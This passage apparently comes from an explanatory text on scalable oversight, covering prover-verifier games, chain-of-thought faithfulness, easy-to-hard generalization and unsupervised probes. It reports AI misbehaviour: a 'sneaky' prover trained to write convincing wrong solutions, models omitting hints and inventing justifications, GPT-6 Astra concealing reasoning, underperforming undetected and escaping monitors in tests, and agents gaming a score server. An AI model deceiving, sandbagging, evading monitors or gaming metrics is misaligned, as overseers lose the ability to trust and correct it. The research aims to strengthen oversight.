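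In each round, the researchers first train the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Then they train the prover in two roles, rewarding it in the helpful role for correct solutions that convince the verifier and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that do. They add the deceptive solutions to the verifier's next round of training, so the sneaky prover has to make subtler mistakes.

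The aim is a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness) and rejects every incorrect solution a comparable prover could write (soundness). Kirchner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the game has a stable solution of the right kind exactly when both conditions hold, but real models satisfy them only approximately. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute led to repetitive nonsense, while one as large as the prover did not become more robust.

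By the third round, the deceptive solutions could be subtle. In one problem, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet with paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. The sneaky prover adds up the areas correctly but gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25, rounds this up to 4 gallons and concludes that each person owes $100. The correct quotient is 2.875, so they need 3 gallons and owe $75 each.

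Unlike most work on combined schemes, OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) tested real people. Seventy-five contractors made 15,983 judgements of whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each. When training rewarded only correct answers, the prover's solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, and people made nearly twice as many errors on them as on solutions written before that training. When training used the prover-verifier game instead, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, they judged these solutions as well as the original ones, although the prover had become much better at the problems.

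The game improved accuracy only about half as much as training for correctness alone did, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". They suggest avoiding it by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for readers. In 2026, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposed such a design, in which developers first train a solver for correctness and then train a "translator" to put its solution into checkable form.

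The evidence about deceptive solutions is weaker. People seemed to get worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes as training went on. But this comes from a pilot with ten contractors who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected it. In the same pilot, solutions from a version without assigned roles became no easier for people to judge, although training had made the verifier harder to fool. A robust verifier may therefore not be enough to make solutions clear to people.

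The contractors could probably have solved most of these problems themselves with more time. The 45-second limit imitates a gap in ability, but it is a poor substitute for problems that nobody could solve in any amount of time. The method also needs correct answers for training, and Kirchner and colleagues can only hope that legibility learned on problems with known answers carries over to others.

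A legible review would give the bank's engineer reasons she could check, but those reasons might not reflect how the model reached its conclusions. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that a reader can verify a legible solution without considering how the prover reached it. The translator explicitly separates the explanation from the reasoning, since one model finds the answer and another explains it.

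### Whether the written steps produced the answer

Supervising a model's written steps gives people control over its reasoning only if those steps produced its answer. Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), using two models that write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as attributing an answer to a Stanford professor, and looked at cases where a hint had influenced the model's choice. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

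The researchers then trained Claude on difficult mathematics and programming problems, expecting that a model that relied more on its written reasoning would describe its reasoning more faithfully. Faithfulness improved at first, but levelled off at 28% on one test and 20% on another.

In a further experiment, Anthropic researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do so in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time, and they often made up a justification for the answer. In Anthropic's illustration, a medical question asks what increases cancer risk, a hint points to fish, and the model argues at length for that answer without mentioning the hint.

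A knowledgeable supervisor would probably reject the argument about fish because it contains false claims. But if the hint had pointed to the right answer, the model could have written a sound justification after the fact, and the supervisor would have approved every step. Process supervision can therefore remove bad justifications without making the remaining ones faithful.

Anthropic's tests were artificial, and the questions may have been too easy to require written reasoning. Hiding the real steps should be harder on a problem that a model cannot solve without writing down intermediate results, which is a good reason not to dismiss chains of thought altogether. But *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports after-the-fact justifications and illogical shortcuts even on ordinary, naturally worded questions without hints, although models trained to reason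 did better than others. The kind of hint also seems to matter. In an experiment described in *Lie to Me* (2026), DeepSeek R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2%.

Two papers, both co-written by Jan Leike, differ on what happens when training rewards the steps themselves. Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision is inherently safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. Kirchner and colleagues warn that any pressure on the chain of thought could encourage a model to hide its intentions. Lightman and colleagues did not use their reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their results cannot settle the question. The risk of hidden intentions seems serious enough that developers should not reward a chain of thought for looking acceptable and then treat it as independent evidence that the model is behaving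 well.

By September 2026, reading the chain of thought had become less dependable for at least one leading model. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that observers were less able to detect misbehaviour from its reasoning. The model's system card, as quoted by The Stack, calls the decrease "substantial". Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes escaped OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

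These findings come largely from tests in which people instructed Astra to evade its monitors, so they show that the model can conceal its reasoning when told to, but they don't show that it usually does. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions overall, and saw no evidence of messages hidden inside innocent-looking text. It still concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought.

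Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, which leaves some reasoning steps outside natural language. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues criticised the original news report for causing undue alarm and said that the company had limited the technique. Even if few steps are unwritten, people cannot read those steps to label them.

### Checking every line without seeing why

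Even when the written steps are faithful and correct, a person can verify each one without understanding why the argument works. For example, the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*² (1 + 3 + 5 = 9). A proof can show that the rule holds for *n* = 1, and that if it holds for some *n*, it also holds for *n* + 1, because adding the next odd number gives *n*² + (2*n* + 1) = (*n* + 1)². A reader who knows school algebra can confirm both steps and still not see why the sum is always a square.

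A picture makes the reason clearer. Adding an L-shaped border of 2*n* + 1 tiles to a square of *n*² tiles makes the next larger square. Someone who sees this can answer new questions, such as what happens if the sum begins with 3 instead of 1. Every square is then missing its first tile, so the total is always one less than a square. By Hills's standard, this ability to use the connection distinguishes understanding the result from accepting it.

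A process reward model scores each step separately and multiplies the scores. This can expose a false statement, but a list of true statements can still omit something important. A review of the bank's update might correctly show in forty steps that names of up to 64 characters trigger the permission check, then conclude that the update is safe. The conclusion does not follow, but a supervisor would notice only by asking what happens to longer names. Checking whether the last step follows from the earlier ones should in principle catch this, if the supervisor remembers what the whole argument is meant to show.

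Longer reasoning is harder to check step by step. If mistakes were independent, a person who judges 99% of steps correctly would get through 200 steps without a mistake only about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). An overview can compensate for some of these mistakes, because a reader who knows roughly what the answer should look like may notice when a long calculation has gone wrong.

The contractors in the prover-verifier experiment judged only whether solutions were correct. To measure understanding, Kirchner and colleagues could have changed a number in the problem after each solution, such as the number of flatmates or the price of the paint, and asked the contractors for the new answer without showing them another worked solution.

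## Learning from easy problems that humans can check

When people cannot follow a model's reasoning well enough to label its steps, developers can train the model only on labeled problems that people understand and hope that what it learns carries over to problems people cannot check. Success on those harder problems is called easy-to-hard generalization.

Training on easy problems avoids the label errors usual in weak-to-strong training, but the model must then generalize to harder problems. Suppose the bank's engineer labels 1,000 very long programs as safe or unsafe and gets 700 right. Her labels cover the kind of program the bank cares about, but nobody can say which 300 are wrong. If she instead labels 1,000 short programs and checks each one thoroughly, she can defend every label, but the model may not apply what it learned to long programs.

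The two approaches can be combined. A model trained on reliable labels for easy problems can grade answers to hard problems, and its imperfect grades can then serve as weak supervision.

### An evaluator trained on easy mathematics

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, started from the idea that judging a solution is often easier than writing one, so a model that has learned to judge solutions to easy problems might judge solutions to hard ones tolerably well, even if it could not write them. They used the MATH dataset, which rates competition problems from level 1 to level 5. They trained on worked solutions to problems from levels 1 to 3, which they treated as easy. For the hard problems, levels 4 and 5, they used only the questions.

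They first fine-tuned a generator, the model that writes solutions, on the easy problems and trained an evaluator on the same difficulty levels. The generator then wrote many solutions to each test problem, and the evaluator scored them. Weighted voting adds up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Suppose three solutions give the answer 12 and score 0.2 each, while two give 15 and score 0.5 each. Weighted voting picks 15, by 1.0 to 0.6, whereas a simple majority vote would pick 12.

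Sun and colleagues trained one evaluator on both step and outcome examples, so it works as a process reward model, scoring each step, and as an outcome reward model, scoring the whole solution at the final answer. With human step labels, this combined model chose better solutions than either kind of model alone. Adding outcome examples made no significant difference when a program had derived the step labels from final answers, perhaps because those labels already contained the same information.

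The evaluator's advantage over majority voting was larger on hard problems than on easy ones. An evaluator with 7 billion parameters also helped choose better solutions from a 34-billion-parameter generator, a setup close to the original weak-to-strong problem. With 1,024 solutions per problem to choose from, the larger generator reached 52.5% accuracy on the 500 test problems.

Sun and colleagues also used a process reward model trained on easy problems as the reward in reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter generator reached 34.0%, just above the 33.0% of the best earlier model, whose developers had used all five levels. Current models score far higher.

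Most of the improvement from reinforcement learning came from easy problems. Before this training, the generator scored 28.8% overall. The separate percentages for easy and hard problems imply that the test contained 238 easy problems and 262 hard ones. Reinforcement learning raised the number of correct answers from 105 to 128 on the easy problems, but only from 39 to 42 on the hard ones. A generator trained with another method also solved 42 hard problems, although that method used no hard questions, so the evaluator's judgements of hard solutions may have contributed nothing to the gain on hard problems.

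A second set of runs, with a weaker starting model, was more encouraging, as the number of hard problems solved rose from 32 to 39. When the researchers instead rewarded correct final answers at all five levels, the model solved only 28, even though this training used correct answers to the hard problems. Because training on all five levels did not give a reliable ceiling, Sun and colleagues chose not to report a figure like PGR.

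The approach also had some success in programming. After training on introductory problems, the larger model fully solved 6.0% of interview-level problems with a single attempt and 10.7% when an evaluator chose among 16 attempts. On the hardest problems, from programming competitions, using the evaluator raised the number solved from 1 to 3 out of 100.

### What the measures of hardness leave out

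Easy training data can work well even without a separate evaluator. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained models on easy questions and tested them directly on hard ones. Their measure is the supervision gap recovered (SGR), with every accuracy taken on the hard questions:

SGR = (accuracy after easy training − accuracy without training) ÷ (accuracy after hard training − accuracy without training)

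SGR uses the strong model's own untrained performance as its baseline, whereas PGR uses a weak supervisor's performance. On four sets of science, mathematics and general knowledge questions, SGR was usually between 70% and 100%. Ten easy examples in the prompt were sometimes enough to reach this range. Hase and colleagues suggest that the examples draw out knowledge the model already has, and that this works at any level of difficulty.

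They measured hardness in seven ways: school grade, experts' ratings, the cognitive skill required, question length, answer length, the number of reasoning steps, and how hard the question was for smaller models. These measures agreed only weakly, so the similar results across all of them are reassuring. But none of them directly measures how long people needed, how sure they were of their answers, or how often experts disagreed, which seem closer to what makes a model's work hard to oversee.

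More importantly, people had already established the answer to every test question. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to questions such as unsolved scientific problems, where almost no amount of human effort produces a reliable label. They also could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions during pretraining. A model that remembered the answer to a hard question would appear to have generalized from easier ones.

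The distance between easy and hard matters too. On college-level science and mathematics, SGR was 74% when the examples came from eighth-grade science and 57% when they came from third grade. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found a more serious decline when they defined difficulty by what models get wrong. They used a standard model from educational testing, in which a test-taker of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

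P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A test-taker has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when their ability equals its difficulty. Kordi and colleagues treated thousands of language models as the test-takers, used their results to estimate the difficulty of every question in six datasets, and sorted each dataset into ten groups by difficulty. They then fine-tuned models on one group at a time. The models improved most on groups close in difficulty to the one they were trained on, and improved less as the gap widened. Some models did worse on distant groups than before fine-tuning.

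Most human measures of difficulty correlated weakly with these estimates. The strongest correlation was 0.56, for answer length in MATH, and several were negative. Questions that people call hard may therefore include many that are easy for models, which would make easy-to-hard generalization look better than it is. Kordi and colleagues think the earlier results may be overestimates for this reason.

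Kordi and colleagues' criticism is strong, but how hard problems are for humans still matters. An overseer needs to know whether training on problems people can check improves performance on problems they can't, regardless of which ones models find hard. If people can check some problems that are hard for models, those problems could make good training data. Kordi and colleagues also used models already trained to follow instructions, which may have had less ability left for further training to draw out than the base model behind Hase and colleagues' main results.

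### Correct labels for easy problems or noisy ones for hard problems

When people can't label hard problems reliably, it may be better to train a model on easy ones instead. In one test on college-level questions, Hase and colleagues found that training on easy questions with 10% of the labels wrong worked better than training on hard questions with 20% wrong.

He, Yin and Peng (2024), in *Guiding Through Complexity*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion for written mathematical solutions. They used a model to divide each hard problem into two or three subtasks, then trained Llama-3-8B on solutions to either the whole problems or the subtasks. Training on whole solutions worked better, even when 90% of them had the wrong final answer. On MATH, the model trained on those solutions scored about 11 percentage points higher than one trained on subtask solutions with only 10% wrong answers.

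The researchers read 60 incorrect solutions from each of several models and counted the steps that were illogical or irrelevant. GPT-4o-mini's solutions were mostly sound, with an average of 11.7% bad steps. The average for one version of Command-R was 62.6%, and training on that version's solutions to hard problems did worse than training on subtasks in four of the five tests. Noisy solutions to hard problems are useful, then, when most of their reasoning is sound. A one-word verdict such as "unsafe" contains no reasoning, so a model can't learn anything useful from a wrong one.

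Combining the two sources helped a little. When half of the hard solutions and a tenth of the subtask solutions were wrong, average accuracy on the five tests was 36.0%, compared with 35.4% for the hard solutions alone. When 80% of the hard solutions were wrong, adding the subtasks raised the average from 33.6% to 36.0%. However, He and colleagues report two different sets of scores for what appears to be the same run, and the lower set would cut the gain from 2.4 points to 1.0. The subtasks also came from correct solutions to the hard problems, which a supervisor would not have for a problem nobody can solve.

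### Three challenges and two hopes

Developers can also combine labels for easy problems with methods that need no labels for the hard problems. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of method, and combinations of them, on data meant to resemble real oversight more closely. The work came from the research training programme MATS, the Anthropic Fellows Program and Anthropic.

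Each method scores how likely a claim is to be true, without written reasoning. The easy-to-hard method is a probe of the model's internal activations, trained on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger. The unsupervised methods include probes trained without labels and a procedure in which the model labels some examples and reuses those labels in later prompts. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

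The first challenge is salient non-truth features, which stand out to the model more than truth does. Canavan and colleagues paired correct and incorrect solutions to grade-school mathematics problems and asked which was better. In one version, the prompt mentioned that "a professor said" the answer was a certain number, which matched one of the two solutions at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

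Natural features also caused problems. On fact-checked political statements, nearly every method followed political leaning more closely than accuracy, even when the researchers prompted for accuracy. When the prompt was about sexual explicitness in news comments, all but one of the unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods followed toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely.

The second challenge is imbalanced training sets. A developer looking for malicious code will probably have many safe examples and few or no malicious ones. Canavan and colleagues tested this with sequences of ten computer commands, making 50%, 99% or 100% of the training sequences safe. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen safe sequence scores higher than a randomly chosen malicious one. Random guessing gives 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, the easy-to-hard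 probe reached 0.87 with the 70B model, and no other method exceeded 0.75.

The probe succeeded despite having learned only from statements about numbers, and the imbalance could not affect it. But with the 8B model it scored only 0.67, while an unsupervised probe trained on balanced data scored 0.75. A developer without correct labels could not tell which of these situations applied. The data was also flawed, because 58% of the safe sequences included commands from a weaker model and none of the malicious ones did. A method might therefore score somewhat higher by recognising which model wrote the commands.

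Impossible tasks are the third challenge. Some questions have no answer that the model could know, and its scores for them should be close to neutral. Canavan and colleagues mixed the mathematics solutions with political value judgements, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. They measured relative confidence as follows, where G is the set of scores for mathematics, P is the set for politics, and μ is the average of each set:

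Relative confidence = ½Var(G) ÷ [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

Relative confidence is 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution, and about 91% if they have the same average but the political scores vary only a tenth as much. Some methods separated correct from incorrect mathematics well, with an AUROC over 0.8, but every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account of the work, adds that the method that reused its own labels came to mark all politically liberal answers as correct.

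The researchers hoped that two methods, combination and ensembling, would help. The first trains a probe on the easy labels while also training it to give confident, opposite scores to "true" and "false" versions of each hard claim. The easy labels are meant to rule out irrelevant features, and the hard claims are meant to keep the probe relevant to the real task. Ensembling adds up the scores of 128 or 256 probes, in the hope that some of them track the truth. The researchers weighted each probe by its agreement with the others or by its success on the easy data, which combines the two methods.

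Canavan and colleagues conclude that no technique performed reliably on all three challenges. Some ensembles avoided being misled by political leaning but not by toxicity. On the malicious commands, every method that combined easy labels with unlabelled hard examples did worse than the 70B model's easy-to-hard probe alone.

The researchers used correct labels to decide which end of an unsupervised probe's scale meant "true", which favored the probes. But they did not test fine-tuning or any weak-to-strong method, so the results do not show that Sun and colleagues' evaluator would fail in the same way. Canavan and colleagues also warn that real failures could go unnoticed, since they could measure a drop of 10 points only because they had the answers.

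### Two rules that agree on every easy case

A supervisor who labels easy problems understands those problems and the rule she wants the labels to teach. She understands what she is teaching better than a weak supervisor does, but she may still be wrong about which rule the model has learned.

Suppose the bank's specialists label 1,000 short programs, all correctly, and developers train a strong model on the labels. At least two rules fit every label:

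- Approve a program if it is safe.
- Approve a program if the specialists would judge it safe.

| Program | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| 40 lines that display a balance | Approve | Approve |
| 60 lines that transfer money without a permission check | Reject | Reject |
| 200 lines that transfer money after checking every account | Approve | Approve |
| The 400,000-line update, which skips the check for names longer than 64 characters | Reject | Approve |

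The specialists would miss the fault in the last program, so a model that had learned the second rule would approve it. Testing it on more short programs could not reveal this in advance. Those programs count as easy because the specialists judge them correctly, so the two rules agree on all of them and a model following either would score 100%.

Other unwanted rules are easier to exclude. If the developers suspect that the model rejects programs with suspicious comments, they can add safe programs that contain such comments. They could also add easy questions on which the professor is wrong. To separate the two rules in the table, they need programs with faults that they know about but the specialists would miss. They could plant such faults, but only of kinds that people have thought of.

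It is unclear which rule a model is more likely to learn. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples may lead a model to rely on an internal representation of truth that works at any difficulty, which would favour the first rule. Burns and colleagues worry that future models will find human judgements easy to imitate, which would favour the second rule. The professor experiment shows that a person's opinion can lead a model away from the true answer, but it does not measure how often training on easy cases would teach a model to follow opinion.

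The engineer could explain every label in the training set and still not know why the model rejected the long update. An evaluator like Sun and colleagues' might help by giving a low score to one step of a written review, so that she could examine that step. She would learn even less from an approval than from a rejection, because under the second rule the model would approve any program whose faults the specialists had missed.

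## Reading the models' internal states

An overseer who cannot tell from a model's verdicts which rule it has learned could try to find out by looking inside it. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). A linear probe reads a property from these numbers by multiplying each one by a weight, adding up the results and turning the total into a probability:

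p(h) = σ(θ · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z)

Here h is the list of activations, θ is the list of weights and b is a constant. The weights define a direction, and activations that lie further along it get a higher probability. Training the probe does not change the model.

Suppose the bank's engineer had a good probe for whether a program is safe. If the strong model approved the 400,000-line update but the probe gave the update a low probability of being safe, she would have reason to suspect that the model had detected a danger its verdict did not reflect. But to train the probe in the usual way, she would need programs she already knew to be safe or unsafe.

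### A search for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a way to train a probe without labels. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Collin Burns was also the first author of the 2023 weak-to-strong paper.

CCS starts with a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for each version. It then subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for the "No" versions, so that the probe cannot succeed just by detecting the last word. Finally, it looks for the probe with the lowest average value of this loss:

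Loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [min(p(yes), p(no))]²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises cases where both probabilities are near 0.5.

| p(yes) | p(no) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

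The first and last rows give opposite answers but have the same loss, so CCS cannot determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy. This requires knowing the correct answers, but they also outline a way to identify the "true" end without them.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five models. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. When prompts began with a series of wrongly answered questions, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS on that model did not fall. This raised the hope that a probe could recover the correct answer from a model's internal states even when the model's output is wrong.

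### Truth or whatever stands out

A year later, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a probe can minimize the loss without detecting truth. In the bank's case, the question might be "Is this program safe?" A probe could return p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 for every program without suspicious comments, and the reverse for every other program. Both terms of the loss would then be zero, although the probe detects only comments. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the same holds for any yes-or-no feature of the questions. The proof does not establish that training would find such a probe, so they also ran experiments.

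The researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, then trained probes to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the CCS probes instead separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They acknowledge that these probes may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt.

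That explanation fits a third experiment less well. The prompt said that Alice disliked capitalism and always misclassified texts about companies, but did not give her answer to the question. Almost half of the CCS probes still predicted the wrong answer she would have given. Two simpler unsupervised methods mostly avoided this mistake, so the effect depends on the method. CCS also agreed with one of these simpler methods more often than chance would explain, even though that method has no consistency condition. The condition may therefore contribute little to the success of CCS.

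*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the difficulty in terms of salience. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions of a question, their wording, but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge. A better adjustment might remove distractions like "Banana", but Farquhar and colleagues expect a deeper problem to persist, because a model that can simulate other people's beliefs will have internal features for those beliefs, and these features satisfy the same consistency conditions as truth.

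The problem of the two rules also arises here. "The specialists would judge this program safe" is as consistent under negation as "this program is safe", so an unsupervised probe could learn either, and its loss doesn't favour the second. A probe trained on correct labels worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, but the bank has no such labels for a program that nobody can check.

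### Models trained to be wrong

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether probes trained on cases where people can check a model's answers still work in cases where its answers are false. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for instance, the model should accept a sum for Bob only if its first digit is one too high, so it should call 23 + 45 = 78 "false" for Alice and "true" for Bob. The researchers made 96 such models from eight base models and twelve datasets. The largest had 12 billion parameters, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

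The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. Their score resembles PGR, but compares AUROC values instead of accuracies. A probe scores 0 if it does only as well as one trained to reproduce Bob's answers, and 1 if it does as well as one trained on correct labels. The best method, a supervised probe on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap. It still recovered 75% when trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest.

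CCS recovered 54% in that harder test, but only 15% when the researchers trained it on all the examples, as its inventors intended. Its supposed advantage is that it can learn from questions nobody can label, but here it did better when trained without them. Encouragingly, CCS rarely switched to predicting Bob's answers when the prompt named Bob, whereas supervised probes sometimes did, especially in the network's later layers.

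An overseer could also use the activations as a warning, even without getting an answer from them. Mallen and colleagues measured how unusual the outputs of probes at every layer were compared with their outputs on Alice's easy questions. The best version of this method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95, without having seen any example of Bob's errors. The engineer could use such a method to detect that the model was processing the long update differently from the short programs she had checked, but she would not learn what was different or whether the verdict was wrong.

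These results partly answer Farquhar and colleagues. A model can represent what is true separately from what a character would say, and probes supervised on easy, trusted cases can often find that representation. But the test was fairly easy for the probes. The models learned to give Bob's answers through light fine-tuning, which may leave their knowledge of the correct answers largely intact, and most experiments used a single prompt format. When the researchers mixed ten or more formats for one model, CCS fell from 67% to about zero, while the best supervised method fell only from 87% to 83%.

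### Nine agents looking for a better method

Probes were used again in weak-to-strong training in April 2026, this time because AI agents chose them. Wen and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find methods with a higher PGR. Each copy had its own workspace, access to a shared forum and a different, deliberately vague direction to explore, such as interpretability or reweighting the data. The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong model was Qwen3-4B-Base, both very small by the standards of 2026. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. This is a form of reward modelling, on which weak-to-strong training had done badly from the start.

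The agents did not have the correct labels. They sent predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. They worked a combined 800 hours over five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the earlier methods that two human researchers had tuned. The agents also found shortcuts that raised the score without solving the problem, and the researchers disqualified the entries where they detected these shortcuts.

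The comparison with the human researchers is not entirely fair, because the agents had far more working hours and could submit as many predictions as they liked. They could learn something about the test data from each score, so 0.97 probably overstates their result somewhat. Results on new tasks are better evidence. When the researchers transferred the best method, adjusting its settings but not its design, it recovered 0.94 of the gap in judging mathematical solutions and 0.47 in judging code. According to Anthropic, the second-best method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. Wen and colleagues attribute the failure on code to the method's heavy reliance on the strong model's untrained judgement, which was much poorer for code.

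A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training infrastructure, produced a gain of 0.5 points, which was within the noise. According to Anthropic's summary, the trial used the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report it used EM Posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the small models. EM Posterior estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong and combines this with the strong model's own prediction. If the technical report is right, the trial is little evidence about the higher-scoring methods. In either case, a method that closes most of the gap between two small models may barely improve a large one.

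### Weighting labels by agreement with a probe

One of the agents' methods combines CCS with weak labels and had a PGR of 0.93. Its contrast pair is a pair of replies, A and B, shown in both orders. If the model prefers A when A comes first, it should still prefer A when A comes second. The method works as follows:

1. Train a CCS probe on each layer of the strong model and keep the one with the lowest loss.
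2. Choose which end of the probe's scale means "better" by taking the reading that agrees with most of the weak labels.
3. Give each example a weight. If the probe and the weak teacher agree, the weight is the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, it is the lower confidence multiplied by a small number, ε.
4. Train the strong model for one pass on a new sample of the data in which examples with high weights appear more often.
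5. Adjust the model further without labels by making small random changes to some of its parameters and moving towards the changes that make its preferences more confident and more consistent when the replies change places.
6. Repeat with 16 random starting points and combine the predictions, discarding the most extreme.

Suppose the probe's confidence is 0.9, the weak teacher's is 0.6, and ε is 0.1 (an illustrative value). The weight is 0.9 if they agree and 0.06 if they disagree, so the method draws an example they agree on 15 times as often as one they disagree on.

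The fifth step scores the model on each pair by multiplying its consistency by its confidence:

Score = [1 − |p₁ − (1 − p₂)|] × |2p₁ − 1|

Here p₁ is the probability that the reply shown first is better, and p₂ is the same probability after the replies swap places. If p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.15, the score is 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76. If p₁ is 0.1 and p₂ is 0.85, the model has the opposite preference but gets the same score. The fifth step therefore rewards firm and stable preferences, whether or not they are correct. Any information about which preferences are correct has to come from the earlier steps and from what the strong model already represents.

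A person can learn from this recipe some general reasons why the method might work. It makes sense to rely more on a label when a second source supports it, and a preference that changes with the order of the replies is plainly a mistake. She could look for cases in which these reasons would fail.

Farquhar and colleagues' objection suggests one way the method could fail. The most prominent feature in the strong model might be which reply is longer. Length would pass the consistency test perfectly, because the same reply is longer in either order. If the weak teacher also tended to favour longer replies, the probe and the teacher would agree most often where length decides the label, and the method would draw those examples most often. A PGR of 0.93 shows that nothing so serious happened on the chat data, but the developers know this only because they had the correct labels. The method itself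 would not have revealed the problem.

The engineer would learn much less about any particular verdict. The probe influences how often a training example appears but is not used in the final prediction. It does not record what it detected in the update, and nobody has to find out what the direction represents. Wen and colleagues also report only one score for the whole procedure, so it is hard to tell how much of the 0.93 comes from the probe rather than from consistency training or combining 16 runs.

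### The "alien" method

Wen and colleagues describe most of the agents' ideas as simple and intuitive but a few as "alien". Their example is Overlap Density, which had a PGR of 0.75. It trains the strong model on only half of the weakly labelled examples, selected by four signals:

| Signal | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Predictability | A simple probe can predict the example's weak label from the strong model's activations, without having trained on that example |
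| Smoothness | Examples with similar activations have the same weak label |
| Density | Many other examples have similar activations |
| Moderate uncertainty | The weak teacher is fairly confident, ideally with a probability of about 0.89 for its answer |

The method puts the four signals on a common scale, adds them up with different weights and keeps the half of the examples with the highest totals, balanced between the two labels. It then fine-tunes the strong model on these examples, using their weak labels.

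Each signal is easy to explain. The first two favour labels that fit how the strong model organises the data, since a random mistake by the weak teacher would probably not fit. The third avoids unusual examples. The fourth is based on the assumption that a very confident teacher may be using a shortcut and a very uncertain one may be guessing. It is less clear why this combination should work, or why the ideal probability should be 0.89 rather than 0.8.

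"Alien" is probably too strong a word, because human researchers had already used the term "overlap density" in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024). There it means the share of examples that contain both an easy pattern, which a weak model can learn, and a harder one, which only a stronger model can learn. A weak teacher can label such examples correctly from the easy pattern, and the strong model can learn the harder pattern from them. Shin and colleagues also devised an algorithm to find these examples and proved that the benefit of weak supervision depends on how common they are. The agents' signals measure something rather different, mainly how well a weak label fits its surroundings, so that explanation does not automatically apply to the agents' method.

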